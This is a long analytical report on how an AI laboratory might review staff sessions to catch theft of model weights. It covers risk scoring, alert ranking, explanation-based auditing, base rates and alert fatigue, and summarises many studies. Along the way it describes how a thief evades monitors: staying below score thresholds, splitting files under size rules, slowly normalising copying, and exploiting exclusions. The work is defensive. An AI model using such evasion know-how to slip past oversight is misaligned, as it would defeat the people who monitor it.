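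The weakness of a fixed review order doesn't depend much on the exact payoffs. If a lab always starts with the sessions that have the highest risk scores and stops when the hours run out, a well-informed thief can avoid review by keeping his score just below the cut-off. Setting aside some hours for a random sample of the remaining sessions makes this riskier for him.

A follow-up paper, *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), adds a warning at the moment of access. When a request looks suspicious, a box may appear telling the user that someone may investigate it and asking whether to proceed. In simulations using more than 10 million accesses and over 26,000 alerts from the same hospital, the auditor did better than under policies without warnings. The overall chance of an audit stayed the same. The gain came from attackers who backed out, so it again depends on a penalty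 they fear.

Because this system commits its audit budget as alerts arrive, an attacker can wait until the end of the cycle, when little of the budget is left. The researchers had to add a correction for this. A lab that draws its sample after the week closes avoids the problem, even if it also uses warnings.

Warnings will lead some honest users to abandon legitimate work. But the hospital's own version, introduced in 2018 for the records of celebrities and other public figures, also makes users type a justification. If researchers had to do the same when copying model weights, reviewers would have a stated reason for each copy, which recordings lack. A thief could lie, but a reviewer could check the stated reason against the project's approvals.

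## How does behaviour analytics choose which sessions a person sees?

A typed reason helps a reviewer who has already opened a session, but the lab still has to choose which of its 3,000 weekly sessions to open. Behaviour analytics software compares activity with a user's or group's usual pattern and scores the difference. Security teams often combine it with fixed rules and running totals, and reviewers start with the sessions that score highest.

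These methods can disagree about the same session. Take the researcher who loaded a checkpoint and saved a modified copy to another storage location. (All the numbers in her example are hypothetical.)

### One session, four scores

A fixed rule requires no knowledge of the researcher. An engineer writes down a pattern, such as any session that saves a file of more than 10 gigabytes outside the project's own folder, and the software checks every session against it. Her copy is 140 gigabytes, so the rule flags it. The rule would also flag the same copy made by a thief, or by a colleague who makes one every day. The reviewer can at least see why the session is in the queue. But a thief who knows the rule can avoid being flagged by saving the copy in fifteen pieces of just under 10 gigabytes each.

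To compare the session with her own history, the software reduces each past session to a few facts, such as which files she loaded, how much she saved and where, and counts how often each one occurs. In her 120 sessions over the last twelve weeks, she loaded a checkpoint in 90 and saved one outside the project's folder in 3. A common score for an action is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of past sessions that include it. The score is close to zero for everyday actions and rises as they get rarer. Loading the checkpoint scores 0.4, and saving the copy elsewhere scores 5.3. If she had never saved a checkpoint outside the folder before, the formula would give infinity, so engineers usually add a small number to every count.

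A peer-group comparison applies the same calculation to other people's sessions. Her seven teammates had 840 sessions in those weeks and saved checkpoints outside the folder in 210 of them, or a quarter, so her copy now scores only 2 because it is routine for her team, though unusual for her. The result depends heavily on who counts as a peer. If the software groups her with researchers who only read checkpoints, the score goes up again. If everyone on a team copies weights freely, a thief on that team also gets a low score.

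Risk accumulation adds up weak signals over several days and raises an alert when the total passes a threshold. Her week might look like this:

| Day | Event | Points |
|---|---|---:|
| Monday | Opened another team's code for the first time | 25 |
| Tuesday | Worked after midnight | 10 |
| Thursday | Saved a large file outside the project's folder | 40 |
| Thursday | Used a storage location that was new to her | 25 |

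With a threshold of 80, her total of 100 triggers an alert, although no single event would have. Without the points from Monday and Tuesday, she would have 65, and nobody would look at the session. A thief who behaves normally all week and takes the weights in one session also gets 65.

### How well does risk accumulation rank alerts?

Security teams call this method risk-based alerting. The software company Splunk and its customers popularised it, and until recently the evidence for it came mostly from their conference talks. One team said it had cut its alerts by 80%, and another claimed an 800-fold reduction.

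In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) carried out the first systematic evaluation of risk-based alerting. They collected twelve rules from Splunk's guides and talks, and reduced ten of them to three assumptions about how real alerts differ from false ones. They added two more assumptions, scored every alert from 0 to 1 under each of the five, and ranked the alerts by score.

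Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Draw one real alert and one false alert at random, and AUROC is the chance that the real one has the higher score. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5. These are the averages over eight datasets, using the time window that worked best for each assumption:

| Assumption | An alert is riskier if... | Mean AUROC |
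|---|---|---:|
| Severity | the rule's author gave the rule a high severity level | 0.72 |
| Accumulation | many alerts occur on the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| Variety | different kinds of alert occur on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| Rarity | its kind has seldom occurred that day | 0.48 |
| Aperiodicity | its kind does not recur at regular intervals | 0.57 |
| All five, weighted | | 0.92 |

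Sorting by severity is the natural comparison, because many security teams probably already sort their alerts that way. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), recommends it as a baseline for any new ranking method.

Uetz and colleagues got the 0.92 by ranking each dataset's alerts with the average of the weights that had worked best on the other seven. Tuning the weights on the alerts being ranked would have given 0.97. The test is fair but slightly generous, because the eight datasets come from only five environments and some contain the same attack recorded with a different tool.

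The improvement matters most to a team that can review only some of its alerts. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, compared with about 29 when Uetz and colleagues ranked by severity. In another dataset, 51 of 1,819 alerts were real, and the top tenth contained 50 of them, compared with about 8 when ranked by severity. An analyst reviewing the top tenth of the first dataset would still open about 919 alerts to find those 43, so 95% of the alerts opened would be false.

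An AI laboratory should be careful about assuming that the 0.92 would hold for its own systems. Seven of the eight datasets come from test networks with simulated users. The eighth contains a week of real activity from a company that runs business software for its customers, but the researchers simulated the attack. In all eight, an intruder breaks in and then moves through the network, stealing passwords or installing back doors. None of the datasets includes an attack by an employee using access he already had.

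This difference probably affects the two best assumptions most. An intruder sets off many alerts of different kinds because he has to find his way around and gain permissions, whereas a researcher who already has permission to read the weights may set off one or none. Uetz and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the method could leave long gaps between his steps, although they think this is harder than it sounds because a single step often triggers several rules.

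The poor results for rarity may not apply to a laboratory either. They arose partly because one attack can cause thousands of alerts, which makes alerts from real attacks common. In one dataset, 31% of all alerts were web server errors that the attacker caused in two short bursts, while the harmless alerts were spread over the day and so looked rarer. Copying a model's weights once would not cause such a burst, so rarity might work better there, but nobody has shown that it does.

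The 0.92 average also depends on counting alerts that come after the one being scored, as well as those before it. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely above the average for severity. A lab can wait for the later alerts if it reviews recordings the next day, but not if it wants to stop a copy in progress.

### Asking for more than one signal

Some systems require several kinds of evidence before they raise an alert. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) tested this on simulated company logs, and false positives fell from about 80 a day to about 6. A reduction that large could determine whether anyone on a small review team reads the alerts.

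A rule that requires two signals before escalating a case misses people who leave only one kind of trace. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) simulated a company with three insiders and tested ten language models on its logs. One insider was merely careless and had put a secret key in the description of a code change. He did nothing else suspicious, so a two-signal rule could never escalate his case, however good the model was. Flynt concludes that the threshold should depend on the type of threat.

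A lab could do that by letting a few events raise an alert on their own. Sending model weights outside the lab's network is an obvious candidate, unlike an unusual login time.

### Tests on simulated employees

Real records of insiders are scarce because companies rarely release their staff's activity logs, so researchers depend heavily on the CERT dataset, a family of simulated logs that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped create. It covers logins, files, email, web visits and removable drives over about 500 days, with a few scripted insiders among the ordinary staff. In one script, an employee browses job sites and then steals data on a thumb drive. In another, an employee whose group has had layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox.

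Glasser and Lindauer, two of the dataset's creators, explained in *Bridging the Gap* (2013) that simulated data can confirm that a detector finds the people who use removable drives more than 99.9% of their colleagues do, but not that those people are more likely to be thieves. The link between drives and theft exists only if the programmers put it there. The same problem applies to any simulated laboratory in which somebody has to decide in advance what a thief's notebook would look like.

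Researchers also tend to pick the easier version of the data. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2, which has 70 insiders among 1,000 users. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, which has 5 insiders among 4,000 users. They conclude that much of the reported performance is inflated and would not carry over to real organisations.

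In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how much the data matters by generating logs with language models that played the 20 employees of three kinds of company, some of whom carried out attacks. Four existing detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT but only 0.69 to 0.82 on the new logs. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. Five security experts rated the realism of CERT's entries at 1.78 out of 5 and the new entries at 4.20. One complaint was that CERT's emails and web pages are mostly meaningless strings of words.

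Results on the new logs may still overstate how well the detectors work, because attacks make up about a fifth of the entries. In the example lab, only one session in 10,000 involves misuse.

When misuse is rare, a detector can also have a high AUROC and still fill the queue with false alerts. Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, trained a detector on another version of CERT. For a scripted scenario in which a system administrator steals a supervisor's password, it had an AUROC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.23. Average precision is roughly the share of real cases among the alerts as an analyst works down the list.

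A separate model trained only on short attacks raised that to 0.81. But when Beadles and Cain added a modest amount of other users' ordinary activity, average precision for short attacks fell from 0.75 to 0.57, while for long ones it hardly changed. This weakness is a problem for a lab that fears a single theft, which random sampling also handles badly.

Even these figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Beadles and Cain used the test results to choose how to weight the parts of their score. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that this gives a detector information it would not have in real use. It also criticises splitting data at random, because the detector then learns from events that happen after the ones it has to judge.

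A score can also depend on who someone is. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model on the activity of CERT's harmless users, with each person's day written out as text. The anomaly score was how badly the model predicted a day's text, which included the person's department and simulated personality scores as well as what they did.

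Researchers usually compare an insider's bad days with everybody's normal days, and in this data more than 99% of such pairs involved two different people. But a reviewer looking at one user needs to know which of that user's days are odd. Angdembay therefore compared each insider's bad days with the same insider's normal ones. The AUROC was 0.68 when the score covered the whole text and 0.85 when it left out personal details and covered only behaviour. Leaving them out improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders.

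So part of the original score reflected who the person was rather than what they did that day. In a laboratory, a detector with this fault might keep sending reviewers sessions from the same few people, perhaps those with unusual roles, whatever they had done that week. Angdembay stresses that an alert is not evidence of misconduct, but a reviewer who sees the same name every Monday could easily forget that.

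Results from live use are much rarer than results from simulations. Ndichu and colleagues examined 87 core studies of alert screening and found that only a small subset included evidence from working security teams.

### Why research makes a poor baseline

Comparing people's activity with their own past activity works best when their tasks change little. It suits a payroll clerk, who opens much the same files every month, better than an AI researcher, who may spend one week measuring the layers of a model, the next preparing training data and the third copying checkpoints to a new cluster, all with her manager's approval.

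Suppose one session in ten at the example lab contains something its researcher has never done before, such as using a new storage location. A detector that flags anything new would send 300 sessions a week to reviewers who have time for 60. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue, but it could also exclude a theft, because a thief's copying may look no more unusual than the activity in the other flagged sessions.

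Changing how much history the software uses doesn't solve this, and new employees have no history to use. Twelve weeks of history may be mostly about projects that have ended. Two weeks provides only 20 sessions per person, and a patient thief can copy small amounts of data for those two weeks until copying looks normal for him.

Peer groups help less than they might, because researchers on the same team often do different work and the groups change. A study of hospital records found medical students among the staff of a psychiatric service because some were training there that week. Grouping by job title would have put them with other students, most of whom were working with different patients.

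Yu and colleagues trained detectors on CERT data and then ran them on their own simulated companies, where the detectors typically flagged every harmless case. This is an extreme example of the problem, because moving to another company is a bigger change than moving to another project.

Better evidence comes from a company that monitors AI agents' sessions and sends some of them to human analysts. *ADR* (2026) reports that the analysts judged 34% of the sessions they received to be real problems, most often exposed passwords or keys. Another 17% were benign triggers, mainly from the company's own security testers. The other 49% were false positives, largely from complicated sessions such as analysing a large codebase. Reading a large codebase is also ordinary work for researchers at an AI laboratory, although the sessions in this study were those of AI agents.

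The code in a notebook may be new every day, while the places where a lab legitimately keeps its model weights probably change a few times a year. A baseline for where weights go should therefore stay accurate longer than a baseline for the commands people type.

### Setting aside what has an explanation

Hospitals have a similar difficulty, because doctors and nurses must be able to open almost any patient's record at short notice. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that looks for a legitimate reason for each access, rather than signs of misuse, and leaves only the unexplained accesses for people to examine.

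An explanation is a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the employee. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. If a nurse who works with Dr Dave also opened it, the chain has two links, Alice's appointment with him and the nurse's work with him. The software proposes types of chain that account for many accesses, and an administrator decides which of them make sense.

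Fabbri and LeFevre tried to explain why employees opened patient records, using a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System. About 12,000 employees accessed records 4.5 million times that week. Simple explanations covered 90% of the accesses, but most of these were repeats, in which the employee had opened the same record before. An appointment, visit or document linking the patient directly to the employee explained only about 11% of first accesses, because hospitals book appointments with doctors, not with the nurses who help them.

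To fill the gap, the researchers grouped employees who tended to open the same patients' records. With these groups, and still counting repeat accesses, the software explained over 94% of accesses on the last day of the week. If that share held all week, up to 270,000 accesses would remain unexplained, far too many to investigate one by one.

Wider explanations also cover more misuse. The researchers mixed in an equal number of fake accesses that paired random employees with random patients. With the first set of records, about 93% of the first accesses that the groups explained were real. This fell to 66% after they added laboratory, medication and radiology records, though narrower groups could reverse some of the drop. Real snooping might be harder to detect than random pairs, because people are curious about colleagues and neighbours whom their own department may be treating.

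For a laboratory, the method has a big advantage over a baseline because even a researcher's completely new work can be explained if somebody recorded the reason for it. The method also assesses each access separately, which Fabbri and LeFevre consider better suited to employees who behave well apart from an isolated lapse.

The hard part is deciding what counts as an explanation. For the researcher's session, membership of the project explains why she loaded the checkpoint, but it doesn't explain why she saved a copy somewhere else. These records might:

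| Record | Who creates it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An approved request naming the checkpoint and the destination | Her project lead | The lead may approve without reading |
| A register showing that the destination belongs to her project | The storage team | It covers every copy sent there, needed or not |
| A planned experiment that uses the copy | The researcher | She could invent the experiment |
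| A reason typed when she saved the copy | The researcher | She could lie |
| An earlier copy of the same checkpoint | Nobody | The earlier copy may have been a theft |

The lab should give most weight to records that someone other than the researcher has to create. Hospitals already have many of these, because they need appointments and prescriptions to treat patients. A lab may have to create some specially, and requiring approval for every copy would slow research. It could require approval only for copies of its most valuable models and accept weaker explanations for the rest.

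Most of the accesses that could be explained at the hospital were repeat accesses. A lab needs to be particularly careful about accepting the same explanation for copying, because every theft after the first would then count as explained.

The hospital's unexplained accesses came disproportionately from people who help many departments, such as nurses who insert intravenous lines. Their equivalent at a laboratory would be the engineers who maintain storage and computing clusters. Exempting these engineers from review to shorten the queue would be a mistake because they can reach almost everything. Their repair tickets could explain their accesses if each ticket named the systems involved.

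If the example lab could explain 94% of its sessions, it would have 180 a week left, three times as many as its reviewers have time to watch. It could rank these by risk score. It should also keep randomly sampling the sessions it has explained, since a researcher with an approved reason to copy a model can still send a second copy somewhere else.

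## Why are most security alerts false?

Nearly all the sessions the lab flags will be harmless, however it scores them, because harmless sessions vastly outnumber thefts. Even a detector that wrongly flags only a small percentage of harmless sessions can easily produce more false alerts than there are thefts to find.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to computer security. It starts with a medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. In a population of a million, it flags 99 of the 100 sick people, but also 9,999 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

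For alerts, let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *r* the false positive rate. Then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*r*)

The example lab had 15 sessions with misuse a year in the earlier sums. Suppose now that it has only one among its 150,000, and that its software flags 90% of misuse and 1% of harmless sessions. In an average year it produces 0.9 true alerts and about 1,500 false ones, a precision of 0.06%. The table shows what happens when the software improves:

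| False positive rate | Sensitivity | False alerts a year | True alerts a year | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90% | 1,500 | 0.9 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 100% | 1,500 | 1 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 150 | 0.9 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 150 | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 15 | 0.9 | 5.7% |

Raising sensitivity to 100% barely changes the precision, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold raises it almost tenfold, which is why Axelsson calls the false positive rate the limiting factor. But precision can also rise while the software misses more thefts. In the fourth row, precision is nearly seven times as high as in the first, but the lab misses 40% of thefts instead of 10%.

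For half of its alerts to be real, the lab would need a false positive rate of about 0.0006%, or less than one false alert a year. The rate would have to be almost as low in Axelsson's own example, an imagined site with a couple of dozen users, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other events, the site's security officer gets about 100 false alerts a day and two real ones.

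The alerts are still useful despite their low precision. A flagged session at the lab is about 90 times as likely to contain misuse as an average one. Reviewers who open all 1,500 flagged sessions have a 90% chance of opening the one with the theft, compared with 1% if they open 1,500 sessions at random.

The formula also doesn't account for how false alerts are distributed. If one scheduled job triggers the same rule every night, a team can deal with hundreds of alerts by explaining one. How much that helps depends on what the alerts are, and finding that out requires field data.

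### What one SOC's alerts contained

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best field measurement. It analyses more than 115 million alerts from four years at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research facility with over 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. The alerts concerned network traffic, much of it from outsiders, so they are only an analogy for alerts about staff sessions.

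The SOC received about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020. From December 2020, after it had improved its rules, the average was just under 25,000. Yang and colleagues worked out the causes for this later period only:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

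Other researchers often quote the 0.01% figure, but almost all the alerts behind it came from one intrusion. In November 2021, someone got into a database server through an account that had no password. No alert fired before or during the break-in. The intruder then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off 1,101 alerts. An analyst cut the server off about three and a half hours after the break-in. Without that case, only 13 of the 14.4 million alerts came from successful attacks, or about one in 1.1 million.

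A quieter intruder might have set off no alerts. Network alerts failed to reveal four of the facility's 11 known successful attacks over the four years. Account holders or other parties noticed those four instead. The alerts were of little use when an intruder stole only a small amount of data, such as passwords or meeting notes.

About 2.7 million of the benign triggers came from outside firms that the SOC worked with to test and audit its security. About 2.5 million more came from failures in the monitoring tool's own logging rather than from anyone's behaviour. The attack attempts also included some friendly activity. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had never documented.

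Yang and colleagues needed two of the SOC's analysts and a lot of manual checking to identify the benign triggers. They counted only clear cases, so the true share may be higher than 49%. The unknown alerts could include attacks that nobody noticed.

A system that automatically blocks suspicious addresses handled 45% of the later alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day. If all nine members of the SOC had done nothing but read alerts for eight hours every day, they would have had about 19 seconds for each.

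### What counts as false?

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes the number in its title from one analyst's impression rather than a count. The study surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Their estimates of how many investigated alerts were real threats varied widely, with one person saying one in every 100 and another saying 50 in every 200.

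The interviewed analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from benign triggers, where a rule correctly detects something the company has accepted. One analyst gave the example of a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, which produces a flood of alerts at a company that has decided to keep using them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers, so the figure is not evidence that the tools were malfunctioning.

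Some alerts do not fit clearly into either group. "Drop table" is a database command that attackers sometimes enter into a website's forms to delete data. One SOC had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently the kind with a fold-down side, and every sale set off an alert. The rule matched the right words, but there was no attack. Whether that counts as a benign trigger or a false alarm depends on whether one judges the rule by its wording or its purpose.

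Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, had come to what looks like the opposite conclusion. Of the 18 analysts and managers they interviewed, 15 said false positives were not a major issue. (The paper's introduction says that none of them considered it a major issue, but its results table includes a few who raised it.)

How much of this disagreement is about words? Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, set the two studies beside Yang and colleagues' and note that the field has no agreed definition of a false alarm. The choice of definition makes an enormous difference to the supercomputing centre's figures:

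| What counts as a real alert | False alert share |
|---|---:|
| A successful attack | 99.99% |
| Any attack, successful or failed | 73%, if all the unknown alerts were harmless |
| Anything that correctly matched its rule | At most 24% |

Definitions probably don't explain the whole dispute. Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, which would cover many benign triggers too. Their interviewees may have used a narrower definition, but they were also judging how much trouble false positives caused, not how many there were. All of them corrected false positives by hand as they came up, and one described his team as pretty good at it. A team like that could have a very high share of false alerts and still not consider them a major problem.

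Both samples were small and non-random. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that false positives are security teams' leading operational burden, which is closer to the complaints that Alahmadi and colleagues heard. That survey is more recent and larger, but it also relies on respondents' accounts of their own work.

A benign trigger can take a session reviewer longer to clear than a false alarm. If a rule mistakes a file of test results for model weights, the reviewer can see the error at once, but if a researcher did copy weights, the reviewer has to check that she had approval. An engineer can also correct a faulty rule, but that doesn't reduce benign triggers.

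### The workload that analysts report

SANS, a security training organisation, surveys SOC staff every year. The answers are self-reported by people who chose to take part. The latest edition, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), analysed 444 responses. Alerts from software on computers and other devices trigger a response at 86% of respondents' SOCs, and automated alerts from the central log system do so at 78%. The most common operational complaint was a lack of skilled staff, reported by 14% of respondents. The most widely reported performance measure, at 70%, was the number of incidents handled. Crowley objects that this only shows how busy a SOC is, not whether it caught the right threats.

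Survey answers also depend on the respondent's role. 32% of these practitioners said management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 59% of executives in a parallel survey.

Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day. He cites the 2025 SANS survey for the claim that two thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, and adds that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

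Those proportions are plausible given the size of the teams. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that a fully staffed SOC most often has two to ten people and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. Ten people each working 40 hours a week can keep only two or three on duty around the clock. With 3,000 alerts a day, each person on duty would have to handle almost one a minute.

### Switching alerts off

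Teams that cannot read all their alerts usually arrange to receive fewer, for example by merging them. When an address scanned 200 machines at the supercomputing centre, the monitoring tool raised a single alert that did not list them. As a result, Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only about half of the alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, but the SOC keeps those logs for only two years.

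Another way to reduce false alerts is to write an exclusion, which stops a rule from raising an alert in specified circumstances. In an interview with Kokulu and colleagues, one manager said he could eliminate every false positive this way, but would then miss some real attacks.

In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined what happens to exclusions after they are added, using nine years of history from SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products draw on. One rule detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks, which an attacker might delete to disable a computer's defences. Upgrades to Microsoft's Defender antivirus also delete and recreate such tasks, so each upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded all deletions by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. The fix was sensible, but the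 rule has no date or condition for reconsidering the exclusion.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that, of 8,234 changes to the rules' logic, 1,642 added exclusions and 304 removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Most removals happen within the first year, and hardly any happen after two years.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's explanation is that people review a rule when it raises alerts they don't want. An exclusion stops those alerts, which removes the usual reason for looking at the rule again. If maintainers were weighing the risks, we would expect them to revisit an exclusion sooner when its rule is the only one covering some method of attack, but the researchers found no such difference.

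Whether an attacker can exploit an exclusion matters more than its age, since the harmless program an old exclusion was written for may still be in use. Among exclusions based on a file's name or location, 64% apply to any program that an ordinary user gives the right name or puts in the right folder. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting a review with the broad exclusions that anyone can exploit, about 12% of this group. They would leave alone the 18% that are narrow and need special permissions to exploit.

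These numbers come from a public collection whose maintainers respond to reports from many organisations. A single SOC might be either more or less careful with its own rules. The researchers used a program to identify exclusions and checked it against 120 changes that one of them had labelled by hand. About 83% of the additions it found were genuine.

The example lab could easily acquire the same problem. Suppose 1,200 of its 1,500 false alerts a year come from approved copies to one shared storage location, and an engineer excludes that location. Reviewers then have about 300 sessions a year to open instead of 1,500. If one theft in ten goes through that location, sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, while precision rises from 0.06% to 0.27%. The exclusion looks like a success by every number the lab sees from week to week. It causes one extra missed theft about every 11 years, so the lab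 is unlikely to learn from experience that it was a mistake.

That calculation assumes that thieves don't know about the exclusion. A thief who notices that nobody asks about copies sent to the excluded location can safely send stolen data there, just as a thief could exploit a group that is never sampled.

An engineer can also misunderstand why an alert was harmless. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases based on real alarms from their own systems. The analysts gave the correct verdict 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. The study was small, but an analyst who dismisses a harmless alert for the wrong reason could easily write an exclusion for the wrong thing.

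Better rules would reduce the need for exclusions. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing less noisy rules, repeats the criticism that machine-learning filters are "end of pipe" solutions, because they sort alerts only after poor rules have produced them. The lab could give any exclusion it still needs an expiry date and a named owner, and keep the excluded sessions in its random sample.

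### From alerts to sessions

The base-rate argument applies fully to session review because it depends on proportions, not volume. At the lab, one session in 150,000 is a theft, a lower rate than the one intrusion per 50,000 events at Axelsson's imaginary site, so the lab's position is somewhat worse.

The lab's software flags about thirty sessions a week, while the supercomputing centre had some 13,800 alerts left every day after automatic blocking. But each of the lab's sessions lasts an hour, so watching the 1,500 flagged in a year would take 1,500 hours. Reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would save 1,350 of those hours.

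The lab would also have a different mix of false alerts. Outsiders scan research networks constantly, which is why failed attacks made up more than a quarter of the centre's alerts. Failed attempts by employees to steal model weights are far rarer. Nearly all of the lab's false alerts would therefore be benign triggers or faulty matches, and it could clear fewer of them in bulk. The centre could account for almost 195,000 alerts by recognising its own scanners' addresses, but two researchers who copy the same checkpoint may have different reasons, so a reviewer has to check both.

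Reviewers can ask about each session when there are only thirty a week, but no SOC could do that with thousands of alerts a day. The lab therefore needs broad exclusions less than a SOC does, and should be slower to add them. Without them, though, its reviewers will clear about 1,670 harmless sessions for every theft that the software flags. They could easily go more than a year without seeing a theft, and may then be less likely to recognise one.

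## Does a flood of false alerts make reviewers miss real misuse?

Security teams use "alert fatigue" to describe people handling alerts more slowly or less well after seeing many false ones. The term covers at least four different effects, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The example lab's reviewers might miss the year's only theft even though the software flagged it. They might never open the recording because thirty others are waiting. A reviewer might watch it when she is tired at the end of a long afternoon. She might be wide awake but fail to notice the copying because she hasn't seen a theft all year. Or she might close the alert because she remembers that this rule has always been wrong.

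| Effect | Evidence that would show it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time for the queue | Reviewers leave alerts unopened or hurry as the queue grows, and catch more when they have more time | More reviewers or fewer alerts |
| Attention that fades during a shift | The same reviewer misses more late in a shift than early, and recovers after a break | Shorter turns |
| Missing rare targets | Misses rise as real cases get rarer, even among rested reviewers with plenty of time | Regular practice on real cases |
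| Learned distrust of the alarm | Reviewers dismiss an alert from a rule with a bad record sooner than the same alert from a trusted rule | Repairing or retiring the rule |

If a team with more alerts misses more attacks, any of the four could be the cause. Telling them apart requires experiments that change one thing at a time, and few such experiments involve security work.

### When most alerts are false

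Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, came closest to testing the effect of false alerts directly. They recruited 52 people through computing mailing lists, an IT security office and two security courses at a US university, and analysed the results from 51 of them.

Each participant played a junior analyst judging 50 alerts about "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Some of these logins have innocent explanations, such as a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Participants had a guide to telling false alerts from real ones, and either escalated or dismissed each alert.

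Half the alerts were false for 25 of the participants, and 86% (43 of 50) were false for the other 26. The participants did not know how reliable the alerts were and got no feedback.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median share of verdicts that were correct | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Median time for all the alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

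The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. The differences in precision and time were, with the second group taking about 40% longer.

The large drop in precision is mostly because the second group saw more false alerts. Based on the averages, the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of the false alerts it saw, and the second about 23%. If the first group had judged the second group's alerts as well as its own, about 31% of its escalations would have been correct. Layman and Roden suggest that people who saw more real alerts became better at knowing when not to escalate, but these numbers give that idea little support.

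Average sensitivity fell from 78% to 69%, which could be chance or a real loss that 51 people were too few to confirm. Participants in the second group had only seven real alerts each, so one miss lowered a participant's sensitivity by 14 percentage points.

The experiment also left out much of what people mean by alert fatigue. It had no time limit, so nobody faced more alerts than they could review. Participants typically finished within 20 minutes, and they had no earlier experience with the alarm that might have led them to ignore it.

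Most of the evidence on learned distrust comes from other kinds of alarm. In earlier experiments that Layman and Roden summarise, operators who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on roughly that share of its warnings. If the example lab's reviewers did the same when 0.06% of alerts were right, they would follow up about one alert a year.

Distrust can also make people more careful. The same earlier work found that operators checked warnings more often when they knew the alarm was unreliable. When they lacked the information to check, they tended to obey every warning or ignore every one. Session reviewers can check an alert against the recording, so distrust should do less harm in session review than it does with a warning light alone, as long as reviewers open the recording.

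### When real cases are very rare

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, did find that people missed more attacks when attacks were rare. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, when each participant would have received only three. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve, dropping by roughly the same amount each time attacks became, say, ten times rarer.

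This is compatible with Layman and Roden's result. Even in their harder condition, 14% of the alerts were real, and they suggest that people may start to miss more real alerts only when such alerts are much rarer.

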